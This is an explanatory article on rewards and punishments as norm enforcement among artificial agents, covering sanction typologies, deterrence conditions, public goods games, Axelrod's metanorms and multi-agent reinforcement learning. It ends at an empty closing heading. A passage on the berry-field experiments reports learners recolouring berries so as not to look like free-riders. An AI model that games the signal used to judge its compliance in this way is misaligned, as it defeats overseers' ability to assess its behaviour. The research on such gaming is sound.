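# Rewards and punishments as norm enforcement among artificial agents, and their effects on intrinsic motivation

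## What are norms, sanctions and intrinsic motivation in an artificial agent?

Norm enforcement among artificial agents means getting software agents to follow shared rules, usually by rewarding them for keeping a rule or penalizing them for breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines an artificial agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment, reacts to changes, pursues its own goals and interacts with others. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and the programs that balance an electricity grid all fit this definition. Such agents can sometimes reach their goals faster by breaking a rule.

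The idea of using rewards and punishments to enforce norms among artificial agents comes from human societies, which use fines, bonuses, praise and gossip. But psychologists and economists have found that paying or fining people can weaken their own motivation to comply, an effect they call crowding out. Whether an artificial agent has any motivation of its own to lose depends on how it works, which varies considerably between agents.

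### Norms and enforcement

A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and that an agent is able to break. Researchers use the term regimentation for system designs that make the forbidden act impossible, so that no enforcement is needed. A platform can regiment its agents by, for instance, intercepting the messages they try to send or controlling their internal states. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, grant that regimentation guarantees compliance but object that an agent may be better off violating a norm that blocks an important goal or a more important norm. Controlling internal states also requires access to the inside of every agent, which no designer has when programs from different owners interact.

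*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an office heater that Alice expects Bob to switch off when he leaves. If he leaves it on, he violates the norm. The paper defines a sanction as a positive or negative reaction to compliance or violation, whose main aim must be to promote compliance. A large heating bill is therefore not a sanction, even if Bob regrets it, because nobody issued it in response to what he did.

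Enforcement is the whole process around a sanction, from noticing an act and judging whether it broke the norm to choosing a response (possibly none), carrying it out and checking later whether it worked. One authority may do all this (central enforcement), or the other agents may do it themselves (peer enforcement). *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) adds self-enforcement, where an agent holds itself to the norm.

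### The varieties of sanction

Nardin and colleagues drew on law, sociology, psychology and computer science to build a typology of sanctions with six dimensions. A sanction's polarity is positive or negative. Its issuer may be formal, backed by a recognised authority or a contract, or informal, as with ridicule and praise. Formal sanctions can come from peers as well as from a central authority, as when a trading partner invokes a penalty clause. A sanction's purpose may be punishment, reward, incapacitation (a temporary ban), guidance (showing the violator how to comply) or enablement (giving a complier more room to act). The other three dimensions are whether the sanction reaches its target directly or through third parties, whether the sanctioner applies it to itself or to someone else, and whether the target can easily notice it.

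A failed deal among neighbours shows most of these. John, Joseph and Mary have solar panels, and a broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour to anyone who supplies at least 1,000 in a month but only $0.02 below that. They pool their output, but Mary neglects to service her panel, it breaks down, and the pool misses the threshold. John and Joseph can ask her for compensation, which is negative, direct and hard to miss. They can tell others that she is an unreliable partner, which hurts her only if those others act on it. They can also advise her to have the panel serviced, quietly trust her less, or let the matter go because her record is good.

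These responses can be divided into material ones, which take something from the violator, and informational ones, which convey information. The typology does not include this distinction. Its closest equivalent is the one between direct and indirect sanctions, which Cardoso and Oliveira, whose work Nardin and colleagues review, had earlier framed as material sanctions, such as fines, and social sanctions, such as damaged reputation. Separating material from informational responses is still useful for machines. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), for example, counts expressed emotion among sanctions and describes agents that pass normative information to each other through "tells" and "hints". A single response can also be both material and informational. A norm-signalling punishment penalizes the violator and indicates which norm it broke, whereas a bare punishment only penalizes.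 Some authors reserve the word "sanction" for norm-signalling punishment, but here it covers any response to compliance or violation.

Yan and colleagues describe a control system for a laboratory yoghurt plant, in which one agent runs a filling station and another estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve. The norm requires each bottle to hold the right liquid, filled to within a set tolerance. When the valve agent's record drops below a threshold, the station agent makes it adjust its flow estimate; after three violations in a row, the station agent orders the valve to clean itself. If the station commits five violations in a row, the agent in charge of the plant stops sending it orders. The paper classes all of these as negative sanctions meant to punish. But if punishment means lowering an agent's payoff, the first seems closer to guidance, because correcting an estimate does not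 obviously lower the valve agent's payoff. Yan and colleagues built the scheme in software and left the trial on the real plant for later, so the example shows that such sanctions can run in a program, but not yet that they make bottle filling more accurate.

### Where a penalty enters an agent

Some agents reason over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer writes down what the agent takes to be true, which states it should bring about, and which plans it may commit to. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language for such agents. An agent receives a norm as a message with four parts: who is under the obligation, the state they must bring about, the deadline, and the sanction for missing it. The program turns the obligation into a goal and ranks it by how important it is to avoid the sanction. In the paper's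 example, a conference reviewer must return a review before the notification date or be blacklisted. If a family emergency ranks above staying off the blacklist and there is no time for both, the agent deals with the emergency and accepts the sanction.

Priorities in N-2APL only have an order. Avoiding one high-priority sanction beats any number of lower-priority goals, a restriction that Alechina and colleagues adopt because the agent's deliberation would otherwise become intractable. Shams and colleagues, whose agent is a planner and not strictly of the belief-desire-intention type, use ordinary addition instead:

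utility of a plan = total value of the goals it achieves − total penalty for the norms it violates

In the earthquake scenario, a working hospital is worth 25 and a survivors' camp 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock carries a penalty of 5, and failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. A plan that achieved both goals and broke only the shelter norm would score 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, against 25 for a plan that ran the hospital alone and broke no norms. The agent would therefore break the shelter norm until the penalty exceeded 18, the value of the camp. Enough small gains can always outweigh a penalty in this model, whereas in N-2APL they never outweigh a sanction that ranks above them.

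An agent can represent a penalty as a fact instead of a number in its calculation. In the architecture of Yan and colleagues, a sanction is added to the agent's beliefs and triggers a plan. One of their sample programs obliges an agent named Alice to reach a certain state within three seconds. If she fails, the program records a fine, and a second norm obliges another agent, Bob, to collect it within two seconds or be removed from the system. Alice loses nothing until Bob or something else acts on the record.

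A reinforcement learner, by contrast, acts by trial and error. It receives a number called the reward after each step and gradually shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever brings the most reward over time. It needs no representation of the norm. Alcaraz describes an earlier system of his, AJAR, in which a separate component judges whether the learner's act was ethical, converts the judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. The learner then optimises the combined figure. Such methods cope well with complicated environments, but Alcaraz points out that they give no guarantee about what the system has learnt. For example, a car that has stopped speeding may have learnt the speed limit, or it may have learnt only which stretches of road brought penalties.

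A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, connected to tools or to a game so that its output counts as action. It works from its context, which includes its instructions, the history so far and messages from other agents. A penalty appears in that context as text, such as a line stating that the agent lost six tokens for contributing nothing. This line can affect the agent only through the model's prediction of the text that should follow, because no utility function subtracts the six tokens and no learning rule adjusts the model. That prediction depends on how the model was trained to continue sentences about losses, rules and fairness. The wording of a penalty may therefore matter as well as the amount, whereas only the amount can matter for the earthquake planner.

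### Training rewards and offered incentives

For language models, "reward" can mean two different things, because developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning before anyone uses them as agents. In training, an algorithm uses the reward to change the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model need not be told about the reward. An incentive offered to a finished model adds information to its context without changing its parameters. Suppose a developer wants an agent to contribute to a common fund. She could score its contributions and train it on the scores, which would change the model, or she could write in its instructions that non-contributors lose six tokens, which would change only the model's input.

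These agents respond differently when the penalty stops. The earthquake planner recalculates with a penalty of zero and may violate the norm at once. A reinforcement learner whose training has ended keeps complying because its policy is no longer being updated. If training resumes without the penalty, compliance may fade, which is called extinction. For a language-model agent, deleting the line about the penalty and starting afresh restores the original conditions, apart from randomness in text generation. If the history stays in the context, a penalty that no longer applies can still affect later outputs. So the claim that an incentive "changed the agent" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the incentive changed the parameters or only the context.

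### The public goods game

Researchers often study enforcement with the public goods game, which reduces the temptation to break a norm to a few numbers. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. In CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a set of classroom instructions, every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, the contributor included. With 20 tokens to start, a player's payoff is

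20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

| What the players do | Payoff of the odd one out | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | – | 32 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 44 | 24 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A player who contributes a token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Players who care only about their own tokens therefore contribute nothing and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32 if everyone had contributed everything. Taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding. A player who free-rides while the other three contribute everything finishes with 12 more tokens than she would by contributing everything too.

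These rules give players a reason to free-ride, but they don't yet include a norm or a sanction. Free-riding violates a norm only if the group expects its members to contribute, and enforcement becomes possible once players can respond to one another. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let people punish each other at a cost to themselves. Their subjects punished free-riders heavily even though they gained nothing material from it, and they punished more the further a free-rider fell below the group's standard. That pattern is hard to explain unless the players held something like a norm. Because punishing is costly, it also creates a temptation to leave it to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

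When artificial agents replace the players, the role of the tokens depends on the type of agent. A planner includes them as values in the sum it calculates, and a learner receives them as rewards. A language model reads them as numbers in text, and it is an open question how far it will act as though it wanted them.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake and not for a separate reward. Someone who contributes in the game because she likes contributing is intrinsically motivated, while someone who contributes to avoid a fine is not. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is a term that the agent's own code computes and adds to the reward from the environment. "Intrinsic" here describes where the reward is computed rather than why the agent acts. An example is a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states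 the agent has seldom visited.

Suppose a learner in the public goods game is rewarded with its token payoff, but its code subtracts 0.7 for every token it keeps. Keeping a token rather than contributing it now gains 0.6 and loses 0.7, so the learner comes to contribute everything. A designer might call the new term guilt, and by the engineering definition it is a negative intrinsic reward. The learning algorithm receives only the sum, so a referee who fined the learner 0.7 per token kept would produce the same behaviour in the same way. In both cases, the learner is not contributing for the sake of contributing.

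Confusing the two senses leads to misreadings of experiments, particularly those on crowding out. A curiosity bonus shrinks as the environment becomes familiar, even without an outside incentive, so someone who mistook the bonus for intrinsic motivation could report a loss of motivation that never happened. Adding an outside reward also doesn't change the formula for the intrinsic term unless the designer has linked the two. In people, behaviour can fall below its original level after an incentive is removed, which is the interesting result because a return to that level would only be extinction.

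Complying when no sanction is in sight does not show that an agent is intrinsically motivated. A trained policy with its learning switched off will also keep complying, simply because it no longer changes. Internalisation, the change by which an agent comes to follow a norm as an end in itself, requires more, and some designs explicitly rule it out. Alechina and colleagues state that their agent's motive is to avoid sanctions and that it need not regard meeting its obligations as desirable. If the blacklist no longer mattered to their reviewer agent, the obligation to return the review would lose its priority.

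## When does a reward or a penalty make compliance pay, and who bears the cost?

An agent that complies only to avoid a sanction will break the norm whenever the sanction is too small or too unlikely. For an agent that simply adds up payoffs, a short calculation shows how large the penalty must be. Finding someone willing to impose it is harder, because punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too.

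### The deterrence condition

Suppose that an agent gains g by breaking a norm, that the enforcer detects a violation with probability p, and that a detected violator loses F. The agent expects to lose p × F by violating, so it complies when

p × F > g

The condition assumes that the agent knows p and F and cares only about its average payoff, and that the enforcer never punishes compliers. If the enforcer punishes compliers with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > g. When compliers are punished as often as violators, a penalty of any size fails to deter violations.

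In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator it exploits gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator thus gains 2. A penalty of 3 that always follows defection reduces the defector's 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the expected penalty is 1.5, and defecting yields 3.5 on average, which is more than cooperating does. To deter defection, the enforcer would then have to raise the penalty above 4, or keep it at 3 and catch more than two thirds of defections.

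At 50 per cent detection, the penalty fails to deter defection against a cooperator, but it does make cooperating the best response to a defector, because defecting then gains only 1 and the expected penalty is 1.5. Two agents that learn from their payoffs could settle into a pattern where one always exploits the other, and an observer who looked only at the average would see cooperation rise to 50 per cent.

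In the public goods game, contributing all 20 tokens costs a player 12 net, so a penalty for contributing nothing must exceed 12 if detection is certain and 24 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent. A flat fine can deter small violations but leave the largest one profitable. Suppose the fine is 13 for any shortfall and the enforcer catches half of all shortfalls. A player who holds anything back then expects to lose 6.5 in fines and gains 0.6 for each token she keeps. Keeping 5 tokens gains her 3, which is less than the expected fine, but keeping all 20 gains her 12, which is more. A fine that grows with the shortfall avoids this problem if it exceeds 0.6 per token when detection is certain, or 1.2 when the chance of detection is 50 per cent.

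### What rewards and penalties cost

The same arithmetic applies to a reward R for compliance, except that p is now the chance that the enforcer notices the compliance. An agent that only compares payoffs will respond identically to gaining 13 for contributing and to losing 13 for not contributing, but the enforcer's costs are quite different in the two cases.

Paying four players 13 tokens each for contributing costs 52 tokens a round. Full cooperation raises the group's total payoff by 48, from 80 to 128, so an outside sponsor would spend more than cooperation adds. The players could fund the scheme themselves by each paying in 13 tokens at the start, but the reward would then work as a penalty, because a player who fails to contribute loses her 13 tokens.

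When everyone contributes in a round, a credible threat of a 13-token penalty costs the enforcer only the monitoring, which a reward scheme also needs. The cost rises with the number of violators. Suppose each token an enforcer spends takes three from a violator, so a 13-token penalty costs the enforcer about 4.3 tokens, while a 13-token reward costs the full 13. Punishing all violators then costs more than rewarding all compliers only if over three quarters of the agents violate. Rewards make more sense for acts that the enforcer needs from only a few agents, such as reporting a fault.

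This comparison leaves out the violator's own loss, which is also a loss to the group unless someone collects the fine. Punishment can also reduce what the violator is able to contribute in later rounds. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of a hunter who is physically punished for staying away from the hunt. He may be more willing to join the next day but less able to help. They object that experiments on peer punishment have largely ignored this effect. Similarly, an artificial agent cannot contribute while its peers have cut it off.

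### Costly punishment among people

Fehr and Gächter's subjects paid to punish others, and groups with that option could reach and maintain almost complete cooperation. If people cared only about their own tokens, nobody would pay to punish, and the threat of punishment would be empty.

Subjects who stay in one group might punish a free-rider to get larger contributions from that person later. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, removed this motive by reshuffling the groups of four after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. About 78 per cent of subjects contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it. Some subjects were evidently willing to pay to punish even though the benefit would go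 to strangers.

The 2011 meta-analysis *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, pooled 187 effect sizes from experiments on incentives in social dilemmas. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for punishment over reward therefore rests more on its lower running cost than on a larger effect. Incentives also worked better when they cost the giver something. The deterrence condition does not predict this, because it includes only the target's gains and losses. Costly incentives may work better because a punisher's willingness to pay shows how seriously the group takes the norm.

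These results don't predict how software will behave. The people in these experiments were already willing to punish, but a payoff-maximising program will punish only if its designer gives it a reason to.

### Leaving the punishing to others

Second-order free-riding, where agents leave punishment to others, can undermine the deterrence condition by lowering p, because a violation carries no penalty if nobody who sees it punishes it. A central enforcer with a common fund does not entirely remove the problem, because agents can also avoid paying into the fund.

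Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, simulated the burden on agents that punish others. They placed 100 agents in a virtual park, half of them litterers. Each agent started with 100 points and switched behaviour if it fell below 50. An agent gained 0.5 points by littering and lost 0.5 by not littering, and each piece of litter took a hundredth of a point from every agent. Some non-litterers gave up points to punish any litterer they met.

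When each punishment took 0.01 from the punisher's score, a norm against littering spread to the whole population if 25 or 50 per cent of agents were punishers. With 10 per cent, littering declined at first, but the punishers' scores fell to the threshold at which they became litterers themselves, and eventually everyone littered. With 25 per cent punishers, the norm prevailed when the deduction was 0.1, had mixed results at 0.5, and failed at 1 and 10. In a further experiment, a public bulletin reported when litter was high, and the other non-litterers could join in the punishing. The norm then prevailed even with 10 per cent punishers, apparently because more agents shared the same work.

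Each litterer in the simulation had a fixed "autonomy" value that determined how many punishments it took to convert it, rather than weighing penalties against gains. The simulation therefore shows how enforcers run out of resources, but it cannot show how large a penalty needs to be to deter littering.

### Axelrod's metanorms

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed to remedy this by punishing agents who fail to punish violators. He called the rule that agents must punish violators a metanorm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his two computer models and set out their rules in full in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

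In the first model, 20 agents repeatedly get a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Each of the others sees the defection with a probability that the program draws afresh for each chance. An agent's two traits are boldness and vengefulness. It defects only if the probability of being seen is no higher than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, the program copies high-scoring agents twice and average ones once, drops the low scorers, and makes a few random changes, or mutations, to the copies.

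Punishers lose 2 points each time they punish and gain no advantage over agents that don't, so vengefulness declines and boldness then rises. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for a million generations each, and the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded it would.

The second model adds the metanorm, under which agents can also punish an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass. The chance of being seen letting it pass is the same as the chance of the defection being seen. Each such punishment takes 9 from the punished agent and 2 from the punisher. A single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment. Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time.

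Galan and Izquierdo obtained the same result at 100 generations, but over a million generations the norm usually collapsed. They traced the collapse to the model's own success. When everyone is fully vengeful, boldness settles at 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. A defector gains 3 while each other agent loses 1, which puts it 4 ahead. If each of the 19 others sees the defection with probability S, the defector expects to lose 171 × S in penalties and each of the others expects to lose 2 × S by punishing, so the defector's lead shrinks by 169 × S. Defecting therefore gives an advantage only when S is below 4/169.

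Hardly any agents are likely to see the few defections that remain. An agent that sees one and ignores it is equally unlikely to be seen doing so. The deterrence condition therefore fails for not punishing, because the penalty is heavy but the chance of suffering it is tiny. Forgiving agents save the enforcement cost of 2 and multiply, and once enough of them have spread, defecting becomes safe.

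Surprisingly, but as this account predicts, raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 in the simulations made the norm more stable, and it held in almost all runs. With the larger gain, agents defect often enough for others to notice who fails to punish. Galan and Izquierdo also cut both the penalty for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, arguing that people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble as much at those who stayed silent. The norm then collapsed quickly.

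The long-run result also depends on how the model copies tied agents. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, examined generations in which nobody defects and all agents score zero. Read literally, Axelrod's rule copies every agent twice in this case, and the program must then discard half of the copies at random. In one example, this random discarding reduced average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation, although no agent had done better than any other. When Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each tied agent once, only 128 of 1,000 runs (13 per cent) ended in collapse, compared with the nearly 70 per cent that they cite for Galan and Izquierdo.

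The frequency of collapse varied irregularly with the mutation rate. In batches of only ten runs, collapse was most common at a rate of about 0.005, where it occurred in 80 per cent of runs, and it did not occur at 0.0001. Mahmoud and colleagues left the exact relationship to further work.

If a norm's survival depends on how a program breaks ties, metanorms have not secured it. The replications do show that the norm fails because agents' willingness to punish drifts down during quiet periods, when there is nothing to punish. A designer who writes all the agents can prevent this by fixing their vengefulness. The designer can also make sure that agents that punish violators also punish bystanders who let violations go unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Neither option is available when the agents come from different owners and adapt to their own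 payoffs.

### Fitting the penalty to the violator

Axelrod's penalty of 9 is the same for everyone. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, explain that a uniform penalty is hard to choose because the right size differs between members. Their example is a file-sharing network whose members should upload what they download. The others punish a member who does not share by blocking it for 30 minutes. If 10 minutes would have been enough, the network needlessly loses 20 minutes of that member's uploads. But 30 minutes is too short to deter a member who gains more from free-riding than it loses from the block.

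Their alternative bases the penalty on the violator's record. Each agent remembers a limited number of recent interactions, so that old offences eventually drop out. Before punishing, it counts the violations and the compliant acts it remembers for that violator and calculates

penalty = (violations ÷ all remembered acts) × violations × unit

where the unit is a basic amount chosen by the designer.

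| Remembered record | Penalty with a unit of 1 | Penalty with a unit of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation in 10 acts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 violations in 10 acts | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 violations in 100 acts | 1 | 9 |

The second factor separates the first row from the last. Both agents violate a tenth of the time, but the researchers want to treat ten violations as more serious than one. Agents use the same formula against those who fail to punish, counting the violators they spared and the violators they punished. The formula counts violations without measuring their size, so a violation that hides one file would carry the same penalty as one that hides a thousand, although Mahmoud and colleagues present the method as adapting to magnitude as well as frequency.

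The test used 1,000 agents in a network where a few hubs have very many neighbours and most agents have few. Agents could see and punish only their neighbours. They learnt from their own payoffs instead of reproducing, which removed the chance element in reproduction that had made Axelrod's model unstable. With a fixed penalty of 9, boldness fell to nearly zero, but average vengefulness ended between 0.4 and 0.7, so many violations would still have gone unpunished. With adaptive penalties and a unit of 9, vengefulness reached 0.7 to 0.9.

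The penalties rose steeply, then fell as the agents complied after a few punishments. The penalty from a single punisher peaked at about 54 for a bold agent with few neighbours, but at only about 23 for a bold hub, because a hub has many more neighbours to punish it. Penalties for failing to punish peaked at 180. The adaptive method also established the norm with a unit of 1, with a peak of 12 for violations, but reforming an agent that seldom punished took about 140 penalties instead of 25. A fixed penalty of 1 failed altogether. The comparison tested only fixed penalties of 9 and 1, so a well-chosen amount in between might have done as well as the adaptive method.

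For a rare offender, the formula gives a penalty far below the gain of 3 from violating. It can deter only if several neighbours punish the same act or one of them sees enough violations for the penalty to grow. Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues removed both conditions in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*. Agents could request a service from anyone in the network, and only the requester could punish a refusal. With a unit of 1, an agent that remembers a single encounter with the violator would impose a penalty of 1.

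In all 1,000 runs, the population ended up very vengeful and very bold. Agents punished violations diligently but kept committing them, because the penalties added up to less than the gains. The researchers then let the punisher ask the agents along the path between the two parties for their records and average these with its own. Total penalties rose above total gains, and boldness fell sharply. This remedy assumes that the agents report their records truthfully.

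Punishers may also run out of resources. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016), in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, gave each agent an enforcement budget that renewed every round, and an agent could punish only if it had enough left. Battery-powered sensors face this kind of limit, as do file-sharers that lose access to the files of every member they block. Under these limits, the metanorm model established the norm in only a few cases. The researchers restored the norm by having agents consider their remaining resources when setting a penalty, because an agent that uses too much of its budget on early violators has nothing left to deter later ones in the same round.

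All three methods let individual agents revise penalties while the system runs. Villatoro and co-authors had earlier adjusted penalties for the population as a whole. A central enforcer could go further and judge a sanction by whether the system meets its objectives, such as keeping files available, rather than by how many agents comply. It could then relax a penalty that secures compliance but drives out useful members, which is impossible with a formula that only counts violations.

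## How do reinforcement-learning agents learn to follow and enforce norms?

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent knows the size and probability of a penalty. A reinforcement learner starts without this information and has to break the norm and be penalised, often repeatedly, before its behaviour changes. The agents around it are usually learning at the same time.

### How a penalty changes a learner's estimates

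The simplest learners keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings. After acting, the learner moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose such a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against a partner that cooperates half the time. Defecting brings 5 or 1, so its estimate settles near 3, while the estimate for cooperating settles near 1.5. Apart from occasional random tries, the learner chooses the action with the higher estimate, so it defects. If every defection carries a penalty of 3, defecting brings 2 or −2, which averages 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each defection then lowers its estimate by 10% on average. After seven defections the estimate is about 1.4, and the learner switches to cooperating. If the penalties stop, the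 same formula can raise its estimate for defecting again.

In the long run the estimate reflects p × F, the same product as in the deterrence condition, but a learner's behavior also depends on the individual values of p and F. A penalty of 60 that follows one defection in twenty also averages 3 per defection. One such penalty lowers the estimate from 3 to −3, but 14 unpunished defections bring it back above 1.5. A learner that occasionally tries defecting will therefore drift back to it between penalties, whereas a small, certain penalty keeps the estimate down.

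Without a penalty, independent learners tend to settle on defection because each compares only its own actions. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so each learner comes to value defecting more highly whatever its partner does. As both shift towards defecting, their rewards fall to 1 each. Neither can discover by itself that cooperating together would bring each of them 3, because cooperating alone brings 0. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) note in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* that learners who exchange no information usually fail in social dilemmas unless the environment happens to favour cooperation.

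Many learners adjust the probabilities of their actions directly, making an action more likely when higher rewards follow it. A penalty lowers the total reward that follows an action, which makes the action less likely. Either way, the learner receives only a number, with no explanation. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well learners pick up rules from that number alone. They trained neural networks to estimate action values in small grid worlds, such as a café and a clothing shop, where a hidden and arbitrary rule forbade some moves and each violation reduced the reward by a fixed amount. After a million steps of practice on each rule, the two types of network finished their tasks without a violation in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of tests.

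The two networks did best (33 and 44 per cent) on rules about where agents may go, which depend only on the square an agent steps onto. Both scored zero on rules about timing or queueing. This fits Alcaraz's worry about the car that learns which stretches of road bring penalties instead of learning the speed limit. The deductions may also have discouraged the networks from moving at all. One network reached every goal when Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7 per cent with both in place. Because they removed both together, the drop can't be attributed to the norm penalty alone.

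### Learning from sanctions on others

A numerical penalty changes only the agent that receives it, but people also learn from seeing others punished. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) conjectures that newcomers come under pressure to conform just from watching a group sanction its members. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes signaling to onlookers as a key function of sanctioning that standard reinforcement learning has trouble capturing.

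Vinitsky and colleagues gave learners access to it. Their agents can freeze one another with a "zapping" beam, and a shared record lists every occasion on which one agent had another in range. Each entry contains what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval. From this record, each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene and returns Ψ, the probability that a member of the group would punish. Training minimises the average of

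loss = −[z × log Ψ + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ)]

where z is 1 if the agent in the record fired and 0 if it did not. If the classifier returns 0.9 and the agent did fire, the loss is about 0.1. If the agent held fire, the loss is 2.3, so training pushes Ψ down for similar scenes.

The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward term. An agent that punishes gains α if Ψ is at least 0.5 and loses β if it is lower, while an agent that does not punish gets zero. In most experiments β was twice α. This is an intrinsic reward in the engineering sense, because it is built into the agent's own code. It deals with second-order free-riding by rewarding agents for punishing what the group punishes. Agents learn whom to punish from the shared record. Since the term does not reward compliance, they learn to comply only because others punish them.

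The first of the two test environments has 16 agents and berries in three colours. Agents can eat berries or spend time replanting them in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Under this rule, a field of a single colour yields three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, so they disagree about which colour to plant, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The second environment has two types of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up the same type. In both environments, an agent's own colour shows what work it did last, and an agent that has only been eating turns grey.

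With the classifier and the extra reward, agents collected more than ordinary learners in both environments, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. In the berry field, the most common colour came to cover more than half the sites on average. Agents did not zap each other less, and in the pollution game they did so more, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they punished. Groups amplified whatever pattern of punishment had arisen by chance early in training. Some ended up with a field of blue berries, which no agent prefers, and punished agents that deviated from it.

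Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after a set number of steps. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's returns rose sharply and then decayed. They could not establish why. One possible cause is that once agents stop committing a violation, the classifier receives no more examples of it and forgets that the group punished it. Axelrod's metanorm model broke down similarly, when too little defection remained to keep agents punishing. The other possible cause is that agents kept zapping cooperators at random during exploration, and the classifier learnt to recommend it. Agents that could learn only from sanctions they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the full record.

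The method also relies on a visible sign of who has violated the norm, because the classifier's input is a single image. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents learnt to recolour berries rapidly so that they would not look like free-riders. Penalties depended on looking grey, so the agents had learnt to avoid looking grey, which is not quite the same as contributing. The researchers changed the rules of the game to remove this behaviour.

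Li and colleagues tested whether language models can also use public sanctions to learn to comply with a rule. A model entered each grid world as a newcomer and had 200 steps to work out the hidden rule, while a red cross marked every violation, its own or another agent's. Claude Opus 5 did best, finishing 55.3 per cent of later tests on a familiar floor plan without a violation. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, but 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models' stated beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief about the rule through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after being penalised itself.

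### Arbitrary rules as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, argue that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general, including the norms that matter for welfare. If learning to punish takes practice, these rules may help by giving agents more violations to punish.

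*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, a 2020 preprint, describes an experiment in which agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One type is poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 steps, and from then on every berry brings 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one caused the loss. A taboo helps because the punishment can arrive much sooner. The environment marks any agent that eats the forbidden berry with a colour that only the other agents can see. An agent that zaps a marked one gains 15 points net, and the target loses 35. An agent that zaps an unmarked one loses 20.

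Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents avoid it. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more stably, although each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. This is probably because aiming at a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the second taboo gave agents extra practice. In the preprint, the benefit appears in the middle stages of learning, while the abstract of *Spurious normativity* reports higher overall returns.

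This evidence about learning to enforce norms comes from an environment that makes enforcement easy. The environment is programmed with a definition of a violation and gives the punisher 15 points for each correct hit, so agents have no reason to leave punishing to others. Where punishers lose points, as the park agents did when they punished litterers, enforcing an extra rule would also use up the resources needed to enforce the important one.

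### A regulator that learns

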